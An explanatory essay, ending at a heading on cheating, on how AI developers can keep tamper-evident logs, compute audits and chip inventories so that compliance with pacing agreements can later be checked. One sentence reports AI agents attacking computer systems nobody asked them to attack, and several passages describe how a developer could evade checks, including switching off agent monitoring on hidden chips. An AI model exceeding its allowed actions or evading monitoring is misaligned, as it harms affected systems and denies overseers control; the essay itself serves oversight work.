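# What AI Developers Can Build Now to Make Later Compliance Verifiable

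## What a developer may later have to prove

Verifying an AI safety agreement means using evidence to check whether an AI developer did what it agreed to do. The agreement may be a law, a contract, a treaty or a public pledge. The person checking may be an auditor, a regulator or an official of a rival government, and may arrive months or years after the work. Much of the evidence they will want exists only while the work is going on, so a developer that expects a check has to decide early what to record, possibly before anyone has written the rules. The available tools include logs that reveal tampering, records of how a developer uses its chips over time, training records that an outsider can partly re-run, hardware that signs statements about what it ran, and outside assessors who work inside the company.

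Some rules are easy to check because a breach is obvious. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, puts AI near the hardest end of the range, alongside nuclear arms control. The AI industry is vast, companies fear that competitors will learn their methods, and states fear that other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

### Training runs, weights and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run sets the weights. Chips run the model on a batch of data, measure how far its output falls from the target, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. A large run repeats this step on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The initial stage is called pretraining, and later stages refine the model's behaviour. At intervals the software saves a copy of the weights,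 called a checkpoint, so that the run can resume after a crash without starting over. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, so engineers commonly delete most of them.

Compute is the processing work that chips do. It can be measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, or as the total number of arithmetic operations. Converting between the two requires knowing the chip's speed and how much of its capacity went to useful work. A chip capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second that uses 40% of its capacity for useful work performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour. At 20% it performs half as many, but the hour is still recorded as one chip-hour.

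The developer is the company that trains the models and makes the claim, and the verifier is whoever checks it. (Harack calls them the Prover and the Verifier.) A claim here must be precise enough for evidence to support or refute it, such as "No training run between March and June used more than X operations." "We train responsibly" is too vague to qualify.

### An invented developer and its three rules

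Take an invented developer that owns 100,000 identical chips. It runs them for a while under no outside rules, and later agrees to three:

1. No training run may exceed a set size, counted in total operations.
2. At most 20% of compute, measured over each two-week period, may go to capabilities research, meaning work aimed at making future models more able.
3. After finishing a new model, the developer must wait 14 days before using that model in capabilities research.

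Two of these resemble current proposals. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours caps on the compute that companies use for AI research and development, and calls waiting periods promising.

Two weeks contain 14 × 24 = 336 hours, so 100,000 chips supply 33.6 million chip-hours. The second rule allows a fifth of that, or 6.72 million chip-hours, for capabilities research. The developer could use these hours by keeping 20,000 chips on capabilities research for the full two weeks, or by putting all 100,000 on it for the first 67.2 hours and none afterward. Under the latter plan, an inspector who visited on the second day would find every chip doing capabilities research, even though the developer was following the rule. Because the rule limits the total over two weeks, an inspection at a single moment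 can't show whether the developer has complied.

The other two rules need different evidence. To confirm that no run exceeded the size limit, the verifier has to account for every run, including any that the developer split in two by saving a checkpoint and resuming under another name. For the waiting period, the verifier needs the date training finished and a record of which model did which work over the next two weeks.

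### Integrity, accuracy and completeness

Suppose the developer's log shows 6.5 million chip-hours of capabilities research over two weeks, just under the limit. That figure could mislead a verifier in three unrelated ways.

A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since the developer made it, and it is accurate if it was true when written. If a manager changed the original entry of 7.5 million the week before the audit, the log would lack integrity. If an engineer recorded a million chip-hours of capabilities research as customer service and nobody changed the entry afterward, the log would have integrity but be inaccurate.

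A record is complete if it covers everything relevant. If the log covers only 95,000 of the chips, the other 5,000 account for a further 1.68 million chip-hours. If all of those hours went to capabilities research, the true research total would be 8.18 million, or about 24% of the fleet's time, even though every line in the log is genuine and correct.

The remedies differ as well. For integrity, a developer can use a cryptographic commitment, a short published value that fixes a file's content without revealing it. If even one character of the file changes, it no longer matches the value. A commitment doesn't show that the entries were true in the first place, so accuracy needs a second source, such as readings from the chips or a repeat of part of the work. Completeness needs an independent total to compare against. A verifier who knows that the fleet supplies 33.6 million chip-hours will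 notice if the entries add up to only 31.92 million. But this comparison can't reveal chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about, which is why completeness is usually the hardest of the three to establish.

Longer reports do not solve this problem. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote of the company's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took that sentence as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

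### Evidence that disappears

A verifier can watch the work as it happens (live monitoring) or test a record of it afterwards (later confirmation). Live monitoring can stop a breach, but it also gives an outsider a continuous view of what the developer most wants to keep secret. Later confirmation can reveal much less, though it comes too late to stop a breach. If the hypothetical developer puts its new model to work on day three of the 14, an audit the next spring may establish this and support a penalty, but the model will already have helped with the research.

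Later confirmation also depends entirely on what somebody captured at the time. When a training run ends, the developer still has the final weights, but weights carry no meter reading. A verifier can make a rough estimate of the compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. The numbers alone will not give the dates of the run, the chips that did it, or whether another run was going on next door. Other traces vanish quickly unless the developer chooses to keep them:

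- the scheduling software's list of which job held which chips, and when
- the order of the training data and the random seeds (the starting values for the run's random choices), without which nobody can repeat the run closely
- the intermediate checkpoints
- the identity of the model that answered a researcher's request on a particular afternoon, which is most of the evidence for the 14-day rule

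Retraining the model in front of the verifier might cost as much as the original run, and without the original seeds and checkpoints it would probably produce different weights. Even an exact repeat would not show what else the chips had been used for.

A developer may also have to prove when a record was made, since a log written in November can be dated March. If the developer gave an outsider a commitment to the file in March, the file must have existed by then. Harack describes a more ambitious arrangement on the same principle, in which the developer's hardware generates commitments while the computation runs. Later the developer brings the data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee, where the commitments show whether it is the data from the original computation. The verifier's test programs then run on the data and release only their results. The tests can stay secret too,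 because a developer who knew them in advance could prepare work that passed them while defeating their purpose. Harack expects a complete system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, but thinks a first version could start from existing technology. In either version, the data can be checked later only if the developer made commitments during the run.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

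In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a later copy of the statement lists 1,386 names. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

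The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools. They also said that intense competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down by itself. A company that could verify that its rivals were slowing would have less to fear from doing the same. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

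*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed in September with a plan. Amodei was worried about AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The plan's first step was to give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to a developer's people and systems so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei called this "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments", cited bank supervisors as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to it immediately. The later steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments.

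In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves its own successors, and the pacing of frontier development generally. Alongside the proposal, Anthropic pledged to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei recommended that the law set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

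Opinions differ on how much these delays achieve. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, while the 14-day wait postpones full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid acceleration. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait pitifully short because it adds up to 84 days over six generations of models.

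A verifier would worry first about the pledge's ambiguous wording. As Häggström quotes it, the pledge covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", runs from the end of the model's training, and bars its use in research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier. Training has several stages, so the pledge could take effect at more than one point. And some research may serve both safety and capabilities.

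Outsiders cannot yet settle any of this. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. The nonprofit evaluator METR now has employee-like access and may be able to look, but the public would see only what METR can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed a different question, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September, after an earlier round of temporary slowdowns, that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

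### Who should set the terms

There is a case against letting companies design any of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is probably sincere but still thinks it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf objects in particular to the banking precedent. Supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it, backed by the threat of severe fines, and Karpf argues that such monitoring does not work without that force. Karpf also argues that pay would compromise the evaluators, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn similar sums from the same funders are hardly independent, while those who earn a fifth as much as the employees doing similar work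 beside them will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluators, who have access only as long as the company allows it. Amodei does want governments to make the access compulsory, so the dispute is partly about who drafts the requirement. The objection has less force against early record-keeping, because even a regulator with every legal power Karpf could want cannot obtain training logs that were never kept.

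It does affect the choice of what to record. If the hypothetical developer records only "capabilities research: 6.5 million chip-hours", it has decided for the verifier what counts as capabilities research. If it keeps the underlying facts (which job ran, on which chips, with which code and model), a regulator who distrusts the developer's categories can reclassify the jobs.

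## Logs that cannot be changed without detection

A developer that records the facts about every job still has to convince a verifier that nobody changed them before the audit. Ordinary log files can't do this, because whoever runs the computer can edit them without leaving a trace. A cryptographic commitment to the whole log, an old technique that takes little computation, makes later edits detectable.

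### Hashes, chains and trees

A commitment starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a fixed-length string called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody should be able to find a second file with the same hash or reconstruct a file from its hash.

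The simplest log of this kind is a chain, in which the developer computes each link from the new entry and the previous link. Each link therefore depends on every entry up to that point. If a manager edits last Tuesday's entry, every link from that entry onward changes. But this exposes the edit only if someone outside the developer already holds one of the original links from that entry onward. Otherwise, the developer could edit the entry, recompute the chain and present the result as the original.

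Chains are also inefficient for checking a single entry, because the verifier has to repeat every step from that entry to the newest link. For an entry halfway along a log of a billion, that means 500 million hashes, or 16 gigabytes of data. A Merkle tree requires far fewer steps. The developer hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one value, called the root, remains.

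Anyone with a calculator can build a small tree by replacing SHA-256 with a toy rule that divides a number by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose four jobs used 250,000, 410,500, 98,200 and 733,200 chip-hours. Their remainders are 750, 733, 494 and 405. Writing the first two side by side gives 750733, which leaves 989 after division. The other two give 494405, which leaves 890. Joining 989 and 890 gives 989890, which leaves 866, the root.

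```
                 866
              /       \
          989           890
         /   \         /   \
      750     733   494     405
       |       |     |       |
   250000  410500  98200  733200
```

If somebody cuts the second job to 310,500, its hash becomes 433, the value above it becomes 689 and the root becomes 963. Anyone who wrote down 866 will notice. (A real cheat would beat the toy rule easily, since adding 997 to an entry leaves its hash unchanged. SHA-256 should offer no such shortcut.)

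To prove that the second job is in the log, the developer hands over the entry and the hashes 750 and 890. The verifier hashes 410,500 to get 733, joins it to 750 to get 989, and joins that to 890 to get 866. This is an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing about the other three jobs except those two hashes.

Doubling the log's length adds one hash to the proof. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries (about 2<sup>30</sup>) therefore takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total. Proofs in working systems are of similar size. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the technique to the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier design that needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

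The log's operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time, producing a signed tree head that it can't later disown. As the log grows, the operator also has to show that the new version contains the old one unchanged. Say the developer adds two jobs the next day, of 560,000 and 120,100 chip-hours. Their hashes, 683 and 460, combine to 515, and combining 866 with 515 gives a new root of 122. A verifier who kept the previous day's root, 866, needs only the 515 to repeat that last step and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

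This is a consistency proof. It needs a few more hashes when the old log doesn't exactly fill one branch of the new tree, but the total stays small. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the best-known system of this kind and gives an upper bound that works out to 31 hashes for a billion entries.

### Publishing a commitment to a private log

The developer can publish the root and keep the entries secret. The invented developer might post the 32-byte root every day at noon. After that, it can't change any earlier entry without contradicting a value that other people hold. It can still edit entries written since the last posting, so a daily commitment leaves a window of up to 24 hours. Hourly postings would shorten the window to at most an hour at little cost. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026)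 describes software for small devices that handles more than 130,000 entries a second in under 5 megabytes of memory, and a developer's job log would grow far more slowly.

Months later, a verifier asks to see a particular entry. The developer hands over the entry and its inclusion proof, and the verifier checks both against the root from the relevant day. The developer should not choose which entries are checked, because it would pick good ones. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, selects the parts to examine at random, and only after the trainer has finished and posted its commitments. If 1% of entries are false and the verifier can recognise a false one, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

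A hash hides an entry only if the entry is hard to guess. In the example above, the proof for the second job gave the verifier 750, the hash of the first job. Even if the log used SHA-256 instead of the toy rule, the verifier could work out the first job's chip-hours by hashing every whole number up to 33.6 million, the most the fleet can supply in two weeks, and seeing which one matched. A laptop could do this in about a minute. If an entry only named one of a dozen job categories, the verifier could identify it immediately.

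The developer therefore adds a salt, a long random number, to each entry before hashing it. Guessing the entry now requires guessing the salt too. When the developer opens an entry, it reveals that entry's salt, so every entry needs its own. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, met the same difficulty when logging a public directory of encryption keys, because outsiders could have recovered users' email addresses from plain hashes. (That directory uses a keyed hash instead of random salt, since its users have to be able to find their own entries.)

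A developer that publishes a commitment must also keep the original records. Valsorda warns that losing a logged key would look exactly like refusing to reveal a malicious one, and an auditor could reasonably treat a lost salt the same way. An inclusion proof also doesn't show that an entry is the only one for a given job. A developer could log the same job twice, once as research and once as customer service, and later reveal whichever entry suited it. The verifier therefore needs a way to search the whole log for duplicates, perhaps by running a program over it in the kind of jointly overseen data centre that Harack describes.

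### Split views, witnesses and timestamps

All of this works only if everyone holds the same root. A dishonest operator could keep two logs and sign tree heads for both, then show a regulator the one in which a million chip-hours went to customer service and show a foreign government the other. Every proof would be valid within its own log. Engineers call this a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent it, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

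If the two recipients ever compare their signed roots, they will find the operator's signature on two different roots for the same log, which proves that the operator cheated. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed three ways to make such comparisons on the web. That draft lapsed, and *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), a critique on the security blog Educated Guesswork, reports no known adoption of the idea by any browser.

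Witnesses are a more practical answer. A witness is an outside party that stores the last tree head it saw from a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new head with a consistency proof, and the witness signs the new head only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Users reject any head that lacks enough witness signatures.

Valsorda requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs share at least one witness, so an operator can't get two conflicting histories signed unless a witness cheats. If three of ten signatures were enough, one group of three could sign one history and a separate group of three could sign the other, even if every witness were honest. Valsorda notes that the people who monitor the log would then need to see signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight shares a member with any group of three.

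Witnesses suit a private log because they never read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* says they check only that new entries were added without changing old ones, and leave others to check the contents. Even a competitor could serve as a witness for the invented developer and learn little beyond how fast its log was growing. Independent witnesses are still scarce, though. The network that Transparency.dev describes had placed 15 devices with trusted custodians, but Google's TrustFabric team operated the whole network.

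A timestamping service does less, only signing a hash together with its time of arrival. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls for such a timestamp from a trusted authority, dated before any dispute. Under the 14-day rule, the developer could get a commitment to its finished weights timestamped and count the days from that time. Without the timestamp, it could later claim that training had ended a week earlier than it did.

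But the service has no idea what else the developer has had stamped. The developer could stamp two versions of its March log and open the more convenient one in November. Witnesses assigned to one named log would refuse to sign the second version. (Signatures of every kind can weaken with age, so records kept for many years may need fresh ones.)

### Certificate Transparency

The biggest trial of these methods has been on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain encryption key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A browser accepts one from any authority on its list, so a single careless or hacked authority can endanger any site.

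In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to intercept traffic to Google from roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. *Black Tulip* (2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, found that the intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those same servers, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Investigators could still use suspicious entries as clues, but they could not conclude anything from the absence of such entries. Fox-IT also recovered serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records, so there may have been other false certificates that nobody ever identified. DigiNotar's certificates were all blacklisted and the company went bankrupt, according to *DigiNotar (2011)*, a case summary from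 the cyber defence research centre CCDCOE.

The attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs that Google pushed the industry to adopt. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to a log. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add it to the log, normally within 24 hours, and the authority attaches the promise to the certificate. Site owners can then watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. Browsers reject certificates that lack these promises. Otherwise, as *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) points out, authorities could leave their bad certificates out of the logs.

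Firefox was late to enforce the rule, starting on desktop computers in February 2025. Keeler (2025), who works on the browser at Mozilla, announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that it would require essentially two promises per certificate. Keeler was glad that Firefox could skip "the complicated Merkle tree stuff" and just check the signatures. Enforcement on Android followed with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

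A browser that checks only the promise doesn't verify that the log operator kept it, so a certificate authority and two log operators acting together could hide a false certificate. Chrome later checks a small sample of promises against Google's record of log entries, but this relies on trusting Google. Educated Guesswork concluded that the system had become, in practice, little more than a way to countersign certificates.

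The logs have nonetheless produced evidence that would otherwise not exist. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a popular internet lookup service, without asking Cloudflare, which owns the service. They were recorded in public logs, where anyone could find them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, and Fina said it had issued them for internal testing.

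Cloudflare missed Fina's certificates for 18 months, even though it runs logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. It had misfiled two private warnings and took up the matter only when Zhang (2025) wrote to a public mailing list in *Incident Report*. Three of the certificates were still valid at that point. "We failed three times," Cloudflare wrote. Its alerts ignored certificates for numerical addresses, and its filters let through so much noise that it hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, since most lookup software doesn't require certificates to be logged and Fina could have issued them without logging them.

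### What carries over to AI

Cloudflare could recognise a false entry when it looked, because a site's owner knows which certificates it ordered, but nobody outside an AI developer knows which jobs it ran. A cloud company that rents out the chips may know how many hours they were used, and an electricity supplier knows how much power was drawn, but neither can tell capabilities research from customer service. With a private log, one verifier has to do the checking that thousands of site owners share on the web. Cloudflare's lapse suggests that even an expert with a strong reason to check can overlook entries in a noisy log.

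AI also has no equivalent of the browser that rejects an unlogged certificate. Chips run unlogged jobs just as they run logged ones. The developer could set its scheduling software to refuse any job without a log receipt, but it controls that software and could remove the check.

Much of the recent work on AI logs aims to prevent developers from writing the logs themselves. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), engineers submit training jobs to a platform that records and signs the details. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which software built into the chips hashes snapshots of a model's weights and sends the hashes to a server the verifier trusts. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a separate machine that receives every output file and can only hash it.

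In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a version that runs during training. (Their "witnesses" are certificates about a training run, not the outside signers described above.) It records training steps in a signed hash chain and replays some of them as a check. On a model with 2 billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The fast version signs with a scrambled program and assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. This is a strong assumption when the trainer is a large company with full control of the machine.

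Split views get less attention. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a tamper-evident record of AI policy decisions, but states that the record has no witnesses and no way for recipients to compare what they were shown. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes posting each root to a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. This would serve much of the same purpose as witnesses, provided everyone knows which ledger and account to check.

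### A false entry and a missing one

Suppose the invented developer gets all of this right. It salts every entry, publishes a root each hour and has ten honest witnesses.

An engineer can still log a million chip-hours of capabilities research as customer service. The next root covers the false entry, witnesses sign that root, and the inclusion proof is still valid years later, but it proves only that someone wrote "customer service" that day. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly notes that putting a record of training data's origin on a blockchain does not prove the origin.

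The commitment still helps here, because the developer had to decide what to record before it knew what an auditor would compare the entry with. If the job's code or a colleague's testimony later contradicts the entry, the developer can't correct it without detection.

Next the engineer runs a second job and records nothing. There is no entry to hash, so every proof still passes. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the missing job never received a number. In the DigiNotar case, serial numbers left on the servers were a sign that some certificates had not been recorded. A verifier of AI work likewise needs evidence from outside the log.

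*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared work into two tasks, accounting for all use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. For known data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests checking a registry of what the chips did, then showing that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

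## Accounting for all of a developer's compute

To find jobs that never reached the log, a verifier has to compare the hours the developer's chips could have run with the hours logged. Compute suits this check because chips are expensive, use a lot of power and take up physical space. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

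### Verified compute allocation disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. The auditors must confirm that the compute they can see went where the company says it did, and that the company isn't using other compute that they can't see. The company therefore has to prove which chips it has as well as what they did. Lifland would like the reports to be public, but regards the checking as the essential part.

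Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI depends on these two tasks, unless it switches the chips off. This holds even for rules that never mention compute, such as the invented developer's 14-day wait. To confirm that a new model did no capabilities research in its first two weeks, auditors have to find out which model ran in every internal job. They also have to rule out that somebody ran the model on chips the auditors don't know about, or used the version sold to customers to do the research and then brought the results back inside. The developer could also evade a rule requiring it to monitor its AI agents by switching off the monitoring on hidden chips.

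Lifland reports only medium confidence in these arguments, but this one seems hard to refute, since one unknown building is enough to defeat any rule about what a model may do. The argument also implies that a developer can start accounting for its compute before anyone has chosen the rule. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate a cap on capabilities compute as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

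### What the developer logs for each job

A week after Lifland's proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how such a system might work. (Reposting the text on a blog the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) said that they had published quickly and weren't very confident in any given detail.)

The design begins with a database that covers all of the company's compute. Each entry gives a job's chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of job:

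| Kind of job | Who ran it | What it used | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, amount of text, transcript | Whether the text feeds into training |
| Using models inside the company | Access key | Model, amount of text, transcript | Whether the text feeds into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
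| Monitoring | Owner | Model, amount of text, transcript | The jobs it watches |

The last column matters because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. An engineer might ask an agent to improve a training method, and the agent might launch 40 small experiments overnight. If the 40 jobs were listed separately, they could look unrelated. The links connect them to one agent and one engineer, so an auditor can add up their compute. The links would also help expose a training run that the developer had split in two to stay under a size limit.

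Some customers have contracts that forbid the developer from keeping their text. For those jobs, the database records only the amount of text, so the auditor has less to check.

### Adding up different chips

The hypothetical developer's chips are identical, so it can add up their hours. Real fleets are more varied. The sample entries in Dean and Larsen's database include chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The database is designed to convert every chip's hours into equivalent hours on one reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100.

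If the invented developer replaced 40,000 of its 100,000 chips with chips 2.5 times as fast, its fleet would have as much compute as 160,000 of the old chips. If it then put 20,000 of the new chips on capabilities research, it would be using 20% of its chips but 31% of its compute, well over its limit.

The developer could also dispute the ratio. One chip may outperform another by much more at training than at serving customers, so no single ratio is right for every job. With a ratio of 1.5, the same 20,000 chips would make up 25% of compute instead of 31%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios in every report. A developer that fixes the ratios before the period begins, and commits to them as it would to a log, can't pick convenient ones afterwards.

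### Sorting the work

Next, the company sorts its jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI and human classifiers. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as any compute that makes AI more capable to any degree, even if the same work also improves safety. It includes training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and any internal use of models that supports these activities.

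The company also estimates its idle compute, meaning chips that are switched off or not running anything. Some are spares, some are out of service, and some are in new racks that aren't in use yet.

The result is a table of shares. Dean and Larsen give two examples, one for a company under no limit and one for a company that has cut its capabilities work to 20%:

| Use of compute | No limit | Capabilities work cut to 20% |
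|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds training counts as capabilities work, so capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. For the invented developer, that means going from 22.2 million chip-hours every two weeks to 6.72 million. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, who pay for it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and would use it to set up something more durable.

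Anthropic has published some real compute shares in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, for 13–20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI used about 12%. In Dean and Larsen's first example, non-capabilities research is also about 6% of all research. But both of Anthropic's percentages are shares of research compute alone, so no one can tell from them whether a company has kept research below a fifth of its total compute.

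### The fortnightly report and its audit

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks, checked by a third-party auditor. Besides the shares, the report would describe how the company and its auditor arrived at them, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

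Sampling projects in proportion to their compute makes large ones more likely to be drawn, which is useful because a large mislabelled project does the most harm. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities research, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If the mislabelled share were 3%, the chance would fall to about 60%. Even when a mislabelled project is drawn, a reader may not recognise its purpose from the company's description.

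The published percentages would not be enough for a suspicious verifier. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which considers checks between hostile states, argues that totals such as the split between training and other use reveal little about covert development, and calls for evidence about each job. Dean and Larsen's database contains entries for individual jobs, which is a reason to give the auditor access to the database and to keep the database after the report is published.

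Companies should also face consequences for false reports. Dean and Larsen propose first including the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then moving them as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. Executives could still lie, or their staff could deceive them, but a chief executive who has to answer for the figures has a strong reason to check them. Dean and Larsen expect the requirement to prompt a lot of checking inside companies.

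### Checking the chip inventory

These percentages are shares of the developer's total compute, so a developer that understates the total can make them all look right. The total comes from the chip inventory. A useful inventory lists each chip by serial number and location, with the dates it arrived, moved and left, and lists rented chips by supplier and contract. The verifier compares this list with evidence that other people hold or that the developer would struggle to fake.

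**Purchase records.** Suppose manufacturers' invoices show that the invented developer has received 110,000 chips. It has 100,000 on its list and can document that it scrapped or sold 4,000, which leaves 6,000 unexplained. The developer can't hide the gap by changing its own records, because the manufacturers keep their own copies of the invoices. It can avoid innocent gaps by recording disposals when they happen, since staff may not remember in 2028 which broken chips were returned to the factory.

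**Cloud bills and accounts.** For rented chips, the verifier compares the hours on the bills with the hours in the database. Checking total spending is cruder but covers more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. If cost were proportional to compute, 6% of Anthropic's compute would cost about $600 million that quarter, which would be hard to hide from a finance department. If a partner paid for the chips itself, the spending would not appear in the developer's books.

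**Power.** If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy, the declared fleet needs 140 megawatts, and 6,000 undeclared chips in the same buildings would add 8.4 megawatts. That increase is large enough to show on a meter, though changes in workload and weather could mask it. Power readings can also help check claims about idle time, because busy chips draw far more power than idle ones. A developer that claimed 7% of its fleet was idle could otherwise hide up to 2.35 million chip-hours of work every two weeks.

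**Site visits.** An inspector should pick serial numbers from the developer's list and look for those chips, to detect any that have been moved elsewhere. The inspector should also pick chips from the racks and look for their serial numbers on the list, because the first check can't detect chips that the developer left off it.

Growth makes a developer's compute harder to account for. If a developer's stock of chips grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, about fourfold a year, it would expand by over 5% every two weeks. An inventory two weeks out of date could then miss nearly as much compute as a cheating developer might want to hide. The developer therefore needs to update the inventory as racks arrive and follow a clear rule for when to start counting a new chip.

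These comparisons work well for known sites, but much less well for a site that somebody else bought, powers and runs for the developer's benefit. Measurements on the chips or the network can add detail about declared machines, but they can't find such a site.

### How a developer could cheat

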